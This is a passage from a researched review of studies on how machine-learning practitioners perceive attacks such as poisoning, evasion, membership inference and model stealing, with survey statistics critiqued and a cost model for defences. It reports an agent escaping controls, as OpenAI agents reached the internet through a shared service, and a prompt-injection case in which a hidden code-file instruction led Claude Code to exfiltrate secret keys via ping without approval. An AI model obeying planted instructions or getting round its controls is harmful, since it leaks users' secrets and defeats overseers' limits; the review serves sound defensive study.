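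The scoring method may contribute to the link between experience and higher scores. Someone with ten years of experience has had more chances to set up access control or trace the origin of data. The paper doesn't explain how the three answers were converted into numbers, but if "implemented" scored higher than "familiar", scores would rise with experience even if knowledge did not.

A cross-sectional survey can't settle this because it collects answers from each person only once, so it compares different people and doesn't measure changes in anyone's awareness. Researchers would have to follow newcomers for several years, or train a randomly chosen half of them and test them all later.

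### Uncertainty about data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied for about two years when the survey ran. Most of the 64 respondents working in the EU reported no change to their ML work. The changes that were reported mainly concerned storage, anonymisation, documentation and collecting less data.

They worried most about the right to be forgotten, under which a person can demand that an organisation delete their data. If one of the bank's customers demands this, the bank can delete her payments from its database, but the fraud model has already learned from them. One respondent saw a contradiction in deletion itself, because a company must keep a link between records and people to find someone's data, while the law requires it to store only what it needs. Another described the GDPR's effect on their work as "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud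 service. Kumar and colleagues had found much the same reliance on the provider.

### Twelve professionals and fifteen students

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, by Kakkad, Chung, Hibshi and Woo, appeared in 2026 and took up both earlier studies. Its first part was a ten-minute online survey of 12 professionals, although the paper also calls it interviews. The researchers recruited them at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university alumni board, so at least some of the answers may be much older than the paper. They set out five hypotheses:

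| Hypothesis | Verdict in the paper | The evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A background in security, ML or privacy influences concern about attacks | Supported for security, and for education in privacy | Faulty statistics |
| Professionals use capture-the-flag platforms to learn about attacks | Not supported | None of the 12 mentioned one |
| Industry policies follow proper security hygiene for these attacks | Not supported | Personal accounts, no check of any policy |
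| Ethics, money and other non-technical factors matter when adopting defences | Consistent | Ratings, with ethics highest |
| Accuracy, time and performance matter when adopting defences | Consistent | Ratings, with accuracy first |

The main result, from the first hypothesis, was a "notable correlation" between cybersecurity education and concern. The data in the paper's appendix don't show this correlation, and if anything, the professionals without a security education were more concerned. Of the seven with one, one considered security extremely relevant to ML and six considered it moderately relevant. Three of the five without one chose "extremely relevant".

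The calculation is also wrong. The paper reports a p-value of 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but this is the probability of getting exactly that table by chance. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers meant to use, adds the probabilities of all tables that are at least as unlikely, which gives about 0.07. For education in privacy, they report 0.001, but their own formula gives 0.177 and the full test gives about 0.73. Even if done correctly, a test on 12 people would detect only a very large difference.

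The simple counts are more reliable. Five of the 12 participants had come across a security vulnerability while working on an ML project. Seven kept up with threats to ML, mostly through social media and other online sources.

The second part tested capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises as a way of teaching. In a CTF exercise, participants solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves they have succeeded. Cybersecurity teachers have long used them. The researchers built two exercises about an imaginary bakery and gave 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University 15 minutes for each exercise.

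In the first exercise, a classifier starts with no data and retrains on every sentence the student types. The student has to choose sentences that raise its confidence above 80% on all six test cases. In the second, a chatbot takes orders and learns from its conversations. The student knows the training data, and the task is targeted poisoning: sending messages that make the chatbot mistake one particular cookie for another product.

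Twelve of the 15 students solved the first exercise and none solved the second. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between ML and security, and they were more positive about CTFs as a way to learn ML. But they had volunteered as "security or CTF enthusiasts" and received 50 dollars, and no comparison group learned the same material another way. The study shows a change of attitude straight after the exercise but can't show that anyone learned to poison a model or stop someone else from doing so. The paper also reports a correlation between the students' field of study and how much they liked CTFs, with a value of 0.006, but the full test again gives about 0.07.

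Only one of the 15 had previously learned about adversarial ML from a CTF platform, while nine had learned cryptography that way. The researchers conclude that most platforms have no adversarial ML challenges, but some exist. *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models attack other AI systems, uses 70 from a platform called Crucible, almost all of them open to the public.

A student solving a poisoning exercise knows that there is a weakness to find, which they would not know at work. *AgentLSD* (2026), a study of AI agents that solve capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, calls CTFs an imperfect model of real security work because someone constructs each one as a puzzle.

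### Recognising a name and spotting an attack

The awareness survey is similarly limited because no question tests whether respondents can connect the definition of an attack with a routine step in their own pipeline. Respondents read the name and description of an attack, then reported whether they knew it. A data scientist at the bank could truthfully tick "familiar" for poisoning and still retrain the fraud model every week on payments that include undetected frauds labelled "genuine".

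Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of ML security influenced how they perceived threats. However, Boenisch and colleagues review experiments with computer science students in which Naiakshina and colleagues found that knowing about security did not guarantee secure software. The students' use of security measures rose significantly only when the researchers explicitly asked for them.

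When Bieringer and colleagues had practitioners talk through their own systems, most lacked the understanding needed to secure them, and some confused attacks on the model with conventional attacks. A survey could better measure this understanding by asking respondents to find a weakness in a pipeline. The Berlin pilot was a step toward this, since its participants had to come up with the threats themselves.

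## Interviews and drawings: how practitioners picture threats to their systems

Bieringer and colleagues asked practitioners to draw the pipeline of a system they were working on, mark where someone could attack it and explain their reasoning. They wanted to uncover the practitioners' mental models, which are people's internal pictures of how a system works and where it can go wrong. Mental models guide what people do even when they are wrong. Someone who imagines that burglars always use the front door will buy a better lock and leave the windows open. Researchers in other areas of security had already used mental models to design clearer warnings. As far as the authors knew, theirs was the first such study of attacks on machine learning. They presented it in 2022 at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security.

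### Fifteen people and a digital whiteboard

The 15 participants came from 11 companies; three worked for the same healthcare company, and two other companies had two participants each. Eight were managers. Of the 14 who returned the background questionnaire, nine had a PhD, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on ML, and six had attended them on security. They averaged 6.6 out of 8 on a short ML quiz, where guessing would have given about 2.7, so any misunderstanding of attacks on their models was not due to a poor understanding of the models.

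Interviews lasted 40 minutes on average. Participants first described a current project and the people involved, then drew its pipeline on a shared digital whiteboard. Next, the interviewers asked where security problems arose, what an attacker would want and which countermeasures the company used, and participants could add their answers to the drawing. The interviewers then showed short descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference. Participants said whether each attack mattered for their project and marked those that did in a different colour. The colours separate the threats people thought of themselves from those they recognised only after reading a description.

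At the end, participants rated how well they had known various attacks beforehand. Only one claimed to be "familiar" with any of them (evasion), though "familiar" meant being able to write down the mathematics. Most had at least heard of evasion, poisoning, membership inference and model stealing.

The interviews probably took place in 2020 or 2021, although the paper dates them to April to July 2019. According to the paper, they were held online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which had not started by then. The researchers also found participants partly through start-up lists from 2020 and April 2021, and they chose the example attacks with the help of a study by Kumar and colleagues that came out in 2020.

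Two researchers labelled the transcripts sentence by sentence and the drawings one by one. The team then added labels for passages where interviewees confused AML with conventional security. Next, two coders independently went through everything again, discussed their disagreements, revised the list of labels and recoded all the material. The final list had 77 labels for transcripts and 44 for drawings.

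Kappa was 0.71 for the transcripts and 0.85 for the drawings. The coders disagreed on 42 of 275 drawing codes, so their raw agreement on the drawings was also about 0.85. Kappa is normally lower than raw agreement, as it was for the transcripts, so the two kappas may not have been calculated the same way. The higher kappa is therefore weak evidence that the drawings were easier to interpret.

### Attacks on models and ordinary break-ins

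The study's first main finding is that many participants did not clearly separate adversarial machine learning (AML) from conventional security. They would start explaining how someone might fool or copy a model and end up describing a break-in to the system.

One practitioner, P12 in the paper, worked in retail and commerce and thought that to poison the company's model, an attacker would have to "get through the Google cloud infrastructure". But the system took in data that users uploaded, so an attacker could upload bad data like any other user. P18, who worked in healthcare, made a similar mistake about membership inference. P18 thought it was possible "only if you break in", but an attacker only needs the model's answers to ordinary queries.

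P20, a colleague of P18, said that an attacker attempting evasion would need to know how and where the company deployed its model, "and which keys we use". Bieringer and colleagues take this to mean cryptographic keys or access tokens, and conclude that P20 had switched from describing how to fool the model to describing how to get past access control. That may be a little harsh, because if only hospitals with a key can submit images, an outsider needs a key before trying evasion. But P20's answer does overlook attackers who already have one.

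P11, a pilot participant, read a description of poisoning with the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that labels every picture containing a smiley as a cat. P11 nevertheless concluded that the "only way" to install a backdoor was through malicious Python modules, and the drawing has the word "backdoor" pointing at them. The researchers accept that their wording caused the confusion. P11 was partly right, because a malicious module could tamper with a model during training, but was wrong to think this was the only way.

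Bieringer and colleagues write that practitioners "often" confuse the two areas, but give examples rather than a count. The same problem came up in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, where the labels for the free-text answers include "Confusion across threat models" and "Externalization of responsibility".

### Mingled but not interchangeable

Alternatively, participants may have cared only about what they could lose, not how they might lose it. P6, for example, worried about people stealing the company's models and training data but didn't say how. To test this, the researchers counted how often a label for an attack on a model appeared with the label for a conventional attack on the same asset.

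| Attack on the model | Conventional attack | Mentions of the first | Mentions of the second | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | Code breach | Not reported | 7 | 6 |
| Membership inference | Data breach | 3 participants | 11 participants | 2 |
| Attack on the model's availability | Conventional attack on availability | 2 | 4 | 1 |

For stolen models, the labels overlap almost completely. Bieringer and colleagues give more weight to the low overlap in the other two rows and to the lack of an obvious conventional counterpart for evasion and poisoning. They conclude that participants mixed the two areas but did not treat them as interchangeable.

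The low numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Of the 15 participants, 11 mentioned data breaches and three mentioned membership inference. If the two topics were unrelated, an average of 2.2 people would mention both (3 × 11 / 15), and two did. The availability figures are too small to interpret. How participants responded to the two kinds of threat is better evidence that they saw a difference.

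### Defences that nobody intended as defences

Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned a defence, and all 13 named a conventional one, such as encryption, passwords or sandboxing (running code in isolation). Eight mentioned a measure that makes attacks on models harder, but often they had introduced it for another reason. P9, P15 and P18 had people check the system's work, though not to stop attackers, while P10 and P16 knew that such checks also made attacks harder. P16's company did not "blindly trust feedback from the user" and would check the data by hand. Two participants retrained their models only to improve them, and another two retrained theirs both to improve them and to protect them.

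An unintended defence can work as well as a deliberate one, but it is easier to remove by accident. If a company thinks of manual checks only as quality control, it may automate them to save money without realising that it has made poisoning easier.

Bieringer and colleagues also define a defence broadly, as anything that makes an attack more difficult. P14 used retraining as a defence. When a model was unsure about certain data, P14's team used that data to train the next version. This could make the model harder to fool, but as with the bank's fraud classifier, it also gives an attacker a way to get chosen examples into the training data. Nine participants believed they already had working protection against attacks on their models, but the researchers did not test whether they were right.

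Participants assumed that conventional threats were real, and none asked who would want to attack their systems. P9 worried about server passwords because "anybody can reverse-engineer or sniff it", and P6 listed the network, the machines, the application and its libraries as things to watch. But seven participants doubted that anyone would have the motive or the ability to carry out an adversarial machine learning (AML) attack. P20 could not see what anyone would gain by fooling a medical model. P9's company let members of the public upload images, and P9 knew that some might try to get around the rules, but dismissed poisoning because the company had not seen much of it yet. P10, however, had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud.

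Four participants also considered AML somebody else's responsibility. P1 called it a "concern of the other teams", and P3 thought the main weakness was a client whose systems an attacker had taken over. These answers may have been correct, but the researchers did not interview those teams or clients to find out whether they had accepted the responsibility.

Five of the 15 participants did not mention AML until the interviewers asked about it, and another five were not very worried about it. The descriptions of attacks changed some people's minds. Six participants said they felt uncertain about AML after discussing it, and five of these six had earlier not mentioned it or given it low priority. After the interviews, many asked about defences against specific attacks. Their earlier lack of concern may have been partly due to a lack of information.

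### Whole workflows instead of single models

The participants described systems larger than the single, isolated model that most AML research papers study. Eleven presented their project as a sequence of steps. Six said their project contained several uses of ML or several pipelines, and in P14's system "the models are chained one after the other". Five placed the classifier within the wider project and its surrounding infrastructure.

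The first of these numbers is the least informative, because the interviewers had asked participants to draw their pipeline, and people naturally draw a pipeline as a series of steps. The interview guide had no questions about multiple models or the surrounding system, so the other two numbers, six and five, are better evidence of how participants thought about their work.

P16, who worked in business intelligence, drew the ML pipeline as part of the larger system. After reading about the attacks, P16 added purple rectangles around the input and the output to mark where an attack could begin. P16 explained that a competitor could corrupt the labelled dataset at the input. At the output, a customer could "ask a lot of questions to the API", the interface through which other programs use the model, without having to break into the system. P16 then drew red arrows to show how evasion would proceed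 and blue arrows for membership inference.

P18's drawing has arrows connecting every component in order and a red star on the most important one, but shows no attacks. P18 added that the company did "not really protect the machine learning part". P1 drew a "data injection attack" as three red arrows leading from one part of the pipeline to the next, and traced the path of every other attack the interviewers described. Drawings like P1's show both the parts of a system, which the researchers call structural components, and the relations between those parts, which they call functional components. Functional components matter for backdoors because someone who marks only the entry point may not realise that the people monitoring the live system need to know about the attack.

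Thinking about the whole system also made it harder for some people to be specific. Asked to describe a threat, P19 said it was "like everywhere", inside and outside the company. P18 first said that all the countermeasures were in the API, then had to consult the documentation to explain what they were. A broad view helps a team notice how parts affect each other, but someone still has to work out what an attacker would do at each point.

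Two of the researchers studied the difference between research and practice in a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their systems. The system surrounding the model strongly affected which attacks were possible. Only 4.1% of respondents let outsiders both submit inputs and access the model itself, which white-box evasion requires. The share rises to 34.6% if the attacker does not need to see inside the model.

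Eight of 11 published black-box evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a query limit in that range. More than a third allowed no queries, and about 16% allowed an unlimited number. Someone who studies only the model cannot know whether an attack that needs 500 queries is realistic, because that depends on a limit set elsewhere in the system.

### Prior knowledge, field of work and recommendations

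Participants with training in AML did not reliably understand it better. P12, who placed the poisoning threat behind Google's cloud defences, was the only participant to report a full course on AML. But P12 reported no course on ML in general, so the questionnaire answer about AML may have been a mistake. P9 reported no training in security or AML but correctly described model stealing as somebody sending in 100,000 images, collecting the results and building a model from them.

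The study has too few participants to rule out that education helps. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* reports a link between security education and concern, but this apparent counter-evidence is no stronger, because it is based on 12 professionals and a faulty calculation.

The participants' field of work didn't predict their views. P10 and P4 both worked in cybersecurity. P10 took attacks on models very seriously, while P4 could not imagine how evasion would work in real life, partly because P4's company kept its development closed. P15, who worked in computational linguistics, had already limited how much text a product generated because of possible attackers. Bieringer and colleagues say their sample is too small to generalize about application areas.

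The researchers make recommendations for companies, toolmakers and regulators. They want better publicity for existing tools and attack catalogues, and security advice that suits the application and what its readers already know. They also want teaching materials for people like P19, who wanted to learn more about membership inference. Because practitioners confuse AML with conventional security, the researchers suggest that tools either require a separate audit for each or combine countermeasures that cover both. They also want regulation to explain risks at several levels of technical detail, so that both engineers and non-technical staff can use it.

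Bieringer and colleagues point to the GDPR as an example of law raising awareness. Several participants brought it up unprompted, and P6 said that because of it "we cannot just ignore the security aspects". The example is plausible but not very strong, since most of the EU practitioners Boenisch and colleagues surveyed said the GDPR had not changed their ML work. Bieringer and colleagues did not test any of their recommendations, so it is unknown whether separate audits, for instance, would have helped P12 see the threat from uploaded data.

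### Is the blurred boundary a mistake?

The researchers labelled these passages "confusion", which makes sense only if AML and conventional security are properly separate. Much of the technical literature also treats them as separate. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), for example, has a table that lists firewalls and patching among the defences against traditional threats, and adversarial training and differential privacy among those against ML-specific ones. But Bieringer and colleagues leave open whether companies should treat the two differently in practice.

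There is a good case for considering conventional security threats and attacks specific to machine learning together. An attacker doesn't care which research field a weakness belongs to, and a company loses a valuable model whether someone copies the file or rebuilds the model from its answers. P9's company avoided putting its models on Android phones for fear of theft, which was sensible even without knowing which kind of theft was more likely. The survey of 271 practitioners also supports P20's view to some extent, because ordinary access restrictions determine whether an outsider can try evasion.

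An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A separate mechanism, called a reference monitor, would check every action the model requests against an explicit policy and block those the policy forbids. The policy may have to change as the task develops.

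One of its cases involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An attacker hid an instruction in a code file, telling the agent to read secret keys from the developer's computer and then run *ping*, a command that checks whether another machine responds. The agent put the keys into the address it was checking, and the computer sent them out when it looked up that address. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could leak data, but it mistakenly let *ping* run without approval. Developers could train the model to ignore such instructions. The paper also proposes stopping the contents of the secret file from leaving the computer, whatever the model does. It argues that this second layer is necessary because determined attackers have repeatedly got around defences built into models, first in image classifiers and later in language models.

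P12 and P18 also thought about the whole system, but they relied on it in a very different way. They expected conventional security to keep attackers away from the model, so they saw no need to consider what would happen if one reached it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes that an attacker can reach the model through a web page, a document or a code file. The position paper therefore focuses on how much damage the model could then do, and puts the barrier behind the model.

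A barrier in front of a system can also look complete while leaving it open to other attacks. P7, who worked in video surveillance, described a one-way connection from the cameras' computers that nothing on the internet could use to get in. This would stop someone from tampering with the footage remotely, but not from standing in front of a camera with a pattern designed to fool the model. Restricting access to training data can leave a similar gap. Among the respondents to the 2023 survey who gave outsiders no access to their training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could alter it without touching the company's database.

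The position paper's approach also has limits. A critic could object that a capable enough agent will get around any controls, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they reached the internet through a shared software service. The paper attributes this to incomplete controls, since the service could make requests that the agents themselves were not allowed to make. It acknowledges that complete controls are difficult to build, and it offers no reliable way to turn an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" into a policy that a program can enforce, because what counts as sensitive depends on the situation.

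The approach is also less useful for systems that only classify. The bank's fraud model is allowed to accept payments, so a policy that blocks forbidden actions would not catch the error when the model accepts a fraudulent one. The bank could hold every large payment for a manual check to limit the damage, but it would have to improve the model or its data to reduce errors. Blocking forbidden actions would not prevent membership inference either, because the attacker gets the information from answers that the bank intends to give.

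Practitioners' ability to sort threats into the right field therefore matters little. P6 and P9 did not distinguish the two fields but overlooked nothing important, while P12 and P18 missed attacks that require no break-in. A team that doesn't know the terminology could still look for such gaps by asking what someone with a valid account, or someone whose data the system collects, could do to the model.

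## Which attacks practitioners have met, and whether their priorities are reasonable

Seven of the 15 participants in the drawing study doubted that anyone had the motive or the ability to attack their model. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had already attacked theirs.

### Five attacks among 139 respondents

The researchers first recruited respondents through their own contacts, then joined online communities for ML practitioners and sent members direct messages, which worked better than posts on social media. They did not pay respondents. The anonymous questionnaire had 32 questions about security, the organisation and the respondent. About two thirds of the respondents were ML engineers, ML researchers or data scientists, and 69% worked for organisations in the United States or Europe.

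Nine people looked at the questionnaire but declined to answer it because they felt they knew too little, had never encountered the problem, or found it irrelevant to their field. People who had encountered an attack are therefore probably over-represented. But up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, who had less chance of encountering one.

Respondents first reported whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of an AI-based workflow, product or system. Twenty-four (17.3%) had, eight of them more than four times. They then described what had happened:

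| What they described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to ML | 6 |
| Conventional attack, such as a botnet or stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five people, or 3.6%, described an attack on a model, so 17.3% is the wrong figure for such attacks. Even if the respondents were a random sample, a sample of this size means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 8%.

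How the replies are classified adds as much uncertainty as the sample size. Two of the three evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Excluding those two leaves three attacks (2.2%). Keeping them and counting all nine unclear replies as attacks on a model gives 14 (10%).

The third evasion report came from recruitment, where job seekers had spammed a system to find out what worked. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Access control would not have stopped them, because labelling the data was their job.

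Respondents described more incidents later, when they explained their views on specific attacks. One had seen users try out different comments to learn which ones the spam filter caught, and share the results. This is preparation for evasion, although the respondent mentioned it under membership inference. Another described a new model that performed worse than the last because one family of malware dominated its training data. A badly configured filter had caused this, although it looked like poisoning.

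About 17% of respondents rated the likelihood of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as high or very high, while half rated it as low or very low. The researchers also asked about the most pressing security challenges before they had named any attack. Respondents mentioned adversarial machine learning 21 times, conventional security 35 times and data problems 52 times, though many of the data answers were as vague as "data security".

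### Reasons for worry and for dismissal

Respondents then read a two-sentence description of each attack, without its name, and rated its relevance on a four-step scale. Poisoning worried them most, as it had in Microsoft's interviews. One description was of a made-up threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it significantly lower than the real attacks, so most were not simply calling everything relevant, though some did rate the made-up threat as relevant.

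The researchers sorted the written explanations by argument. They left out backdoors, which they considered too similar to poisoning.

| Attack | Common reasons for calling it relevant | Common reasons for calling it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Matters in this application (10), harms performance (9) | Outsiders cannot reach the data (14), does not fit the use case (9), no credible attacker (8) |
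| Evasion | Harms performance (11), leads to wrong decisions (4), easy to do (4) | Outsiders cannot reach the data (11), does not fit the use case (10), no credible attacker (7) |
| Membership inference | Data breach (21), leaks business information (3), breaks regulations (3) | Does not fit the use case (10), data not sensitive (9) |
| Model stealing | Loss of intellectual property (8), harm to the business (5), profit for a competitor (5) | Does not fit the use case (13), outsiders cannot query the model (7), hard to do (4) |

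Many of the dismissals are sensible. If the training data is public anyway, membership inference reveals little, and a company that constantly replaces its model loses less when someone copies an old version. One respondent worked with podcast audio that several distributors stored, so an attacker would have had to corrupt it in several places.

Other respondents who dismissed attacks made the same mistakes as participants in the drawing study. Five replies about evasion referred to the training data, which evasion does not alter. Another respondent considered evasion unlikely because the company used multifactor login, access roles, logging and encryption, but none of these stops a customer with an account. The claim that "no one can access the training samples" is true only if the people who label them have no access either.

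### What went with exposure, defences and concern

None of the factors the researchers tested significantly predicted who had experienced a circumvention. They tested an organisation's field, its size and how long it had used models in production, as well as a respondent's technical role and knowledge of AML (both p = 0.15). This is weak evidence that these factors don't matter, because only 24 people had experienced a circumvention and the category mixed attacks on models with botnets and stolen computing power. A factor that made only poisoning more likely would have been hard to detect.

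Respondents could tick up to seven defences, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. They ticked more if they had experienced a circumvention (p = 0.012), if they expected to become a target (p = 0.013) or if their organisation had more experience with AI (p = 0.004). Company size made no significant difference.

Organisations that reported an attack may have more defences because they added them afterwards. But an organisation with a working incident response process also notices more attacks, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they cannot separate the two explanations. If the second is even partly right, some of the respondents who reported few defences and no incidents were attacked without noticing.

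The 40 respondents who reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning rated every real attack as more relevant than the other 99 did, and had more defences in place (p = 0.0024). The researchers point out that the cause could run either way, because people who worry about attacks have a reason to read about them. IT security companies were more concerned than others about backdoors, evasion and membership inference. Healthcare organisations were no more concerned than others about membership inference (p = 0.7), although they hold the kind of records it can expose.

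### What outsiders can reach

An attack is possible only if outsiders have the access it requires, and practitioners can report that access more reliably than attacks they may have missed. For their 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues used the threat models of the six most studied attacks to list what each one requires. For example, to use a backdoor planted through the training data, an outsider must be able to change that data and later submit an input with the trigger, while someone who supplies a model that already contains a backdoor only needs to submit the input. They asked practitioners whether a third party could access the training data and the model's parameters, inputs and outputs, and how many queries the third party could make.

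| Attack | What an outsider needs | Respondents whose systems allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor, planted through the training data | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs, without access to the model | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Test data and outputs | 37.3% |
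| Property inference | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

Property inference means working out general facts about the training data from the model's parameters.

These percentages are a little low because the totals include people who skipped questions. Of the 271 respondents, 203 answered all four questions about access. Among those 203, about 44% let outsiders submit queries and see the answers but nothing else, and about a third gave outsiders no access.

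Grosse and colleagues conclude that academic papers tend to assume too powerful an attacker. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered even more. If the bank retrains its fraud model on a million payments, an attacker would have to tamper with at least 100,000 of them to match these papers. The researchers compared these shares with how much training data respondents took from public sources, where an outsider might alter it. About 30% of respondents took none, another 20% took less than a tenth, and at most 11% took between 10% and 30%, the range most of the papers studied.

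This comparison makes respondents look safer than they are. An attacker who can alter half of the data can also alter a tenth, so the count should also include everyone above the range, which brings it to at most about 29%. The comparison undercounts for queries too, because 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000, in addition to the 4.8% who set the limit between 100 and 1,000. The researchers estimate that an evasion attack that needs fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the systems.

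However, one attacker doesn't control all the data from a public source, and nobody asked how carefully companies check it. The survey supports the claim that researchers have studied some uncommon situations, but not the stronger claim that published attacks would fail against most systems that outsiders can query.

Respondents' knowledge of AI security made no measurable difference to how much access they gave. The researchers suspect that access depends on the business model or the application. For example, the bank has to let shops query its model in order to sell fraud scores, however well its staff understand model stealing.

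The researchers also asked respondents to rate, on a scale up to 100, how easily they could detect an attack. The answers clustered around the middle, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

### Blurred logos instead of gradients

An attack also has to be worth the effort. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers usually use simpler methods than those in the research literature. A gradient shows how a model's output responds to a small change in each part of the input, and white-box attackers use it to calculate the most effective change. The authors, some of whom worked at Meta and Norton, wanted to know whether criminals do this.

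They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then turned to a cybersecurity company whose image classifiers look for phishing pages, fake websites that imitate a real company to collect passwords. The system passes low-confidence cases to a human analyst.

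In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Its results were uncertain for 9,174 of those imitating the 40 most targeted websites. Two authors checked screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 screenshots. The other pages they checked had produced uncertain results only because they looked unfamiliar, for instance because a company had a new logo.

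The 100 candidates used simple tricks, sometimes several at once. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it and 16 left out the company's name. Some misspelled words such as "password" so that software searching for them would miss them. Phishers have used tricks like these against text recognition for decades. The authors are confident that none of the tricks required computing gradients, but admit that they can't be certain without asking the attackers.

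A bigger problem with the sample is that it includes only pages that had made the system unsure. A well-made adversarial example would make the system confident that a phishing page is genuine, so the page would never have reached the analysts or been included in the study. The case study shows that simple tricks are common among the pages the system struggled with, but it provides little evidence about the pages that fooled the system completely.

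Blurring a logo to get past an image classifier is also evasion. The study describes how attackers fool models, though it is easy to misread as evidence that they don't. Their methods affect what the security company needs to buy. Training the model on blurred and cropped logos is likely to help more than protecting it against carefully calculated changes to single pixels.

Apruzzese and colleagues base their wider argument on cost. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks that are more common already get past detection. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that 27% did not mention cost. They want researchers to estimate the cost to both attacker and defender.

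Their account of practitioners' views is less reliable. They say the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues showed a general consensus of "Why do so?" on defences, but the 139 respondents had no such consensus. For poisoning, 69 replies explained why it was relevant and 51 why it was not, and for membership inference the replies were evenly split.

### What the incident records miss

These low numbers may leave out attacks that nobody noticed. A stolen model still works as before, so its owner may not notice the theft. In 2020, security analysts at the organisations Microsoft interviewed had no view into their ML environments, so they could hardly have reported an attack there.

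Published collections of incidents are small. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones for a total of 32. Many of these incidents happened because organisations had not followed ordinary security and privacy practices, which supports the practitioners who put conventional security first. But published reports often left out important facts about the company and its application, so it was hard to tell what the attackers wanted. Later that year, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that people who report or collect such incidents still lacked practical standards for doing so.

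By 2026 this had improved little. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that existing procedures partly cover data leaks, but that organisations have no clear way to detect model theft, tampering with models or adversarial inputs, or to trace who was responsible. Records of attacks would therefore include far more data leaks than stolen models, even if both were equally common.

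The clearest change since the two surveys concerns agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) plots incidents from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It reports a growing number of AI incidents, a large fraction of which involve language models and agents, and a significant fraction of those are security-related. The increase could mean that attacks have become more likely, that more companies use agents, or that more people report problems. Telling these apart would require knowing how many agents are in use.

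Pustozerova and colleagues still see few documented incidents of attacks calculated against a particular model, and write that attackers prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers. They cite earlier work by Apruzzese, Grosse and their colleagues, so their account is not fully independent of it, and they add no new measurement of how often anyone attacks a classifier like the bank's.

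New EU rules will produce official incident reports, but probably not a full count of attacks. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, this duty depends on harm, so a provider need not report a compromised system until the compromise causes harm that the law recognises. The law also requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months, but a slow attack may continue for longer than the logs are kept.

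### When a defence pays for itself

A team that has to decide on a defence cannot wait for better statistics. Suppose the bank considers checking suspicious fraud labels by hand before each retraining, as a defence against poisoning. The checks cost C a year, a successful attack would cost the bank L, and the checks would avert a share e of that loss. If p is the probability of an attack in a given year, the checks save e × p × L a year on average. They pay for themselves when this exceeds C, which means when

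p > C / (eL)

With C = 150,000 euros, e = 0.5 and L = 2 million euros, the threshold is 150,000 / 1,000,000, or 15%. At a true probability of 5%, the checks save 50,000 euros a year on average, a third of their cost. At 30%, they save 300,000 euros, twice their cost. The formula assumes at most one attack a year. If there may be more, p becomes the expected number of attacks a year.

The survey of 139 practitioners can't establish whether the bank is above or below the 15% threshold. 17.3% of respondents had met some form of circumvention, which is above the threshold, but only 3.6% described an attack on a model. Neither figure is a yearly probability, since respondents reported everything they had ever experienced, and both leave out whatever they failed to notice.

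The bank's own history helps only if somebody was watching. Suppose its monitoring notices a share d of attacks. The chance of five years without a single noticed attack is then (1 − pd)^5:

| Share of attacks the bank notices | If the yearly probability is 5% | If the yearly probability is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 98% | 86% |
| 90% | 79% | 21% |

A bank that notices only one attack in ten will most likely have a clean record whether or not the defence is worth buying. If it notices nine in ten, five years without a detected attack are nearly four times as likely under the lower attack probability, at which the defence would waste money, so a clean record is a real reason not to buy it. "We have never been attacked" is therefore almost no argument against a defence when it comes from a team without monitoring.

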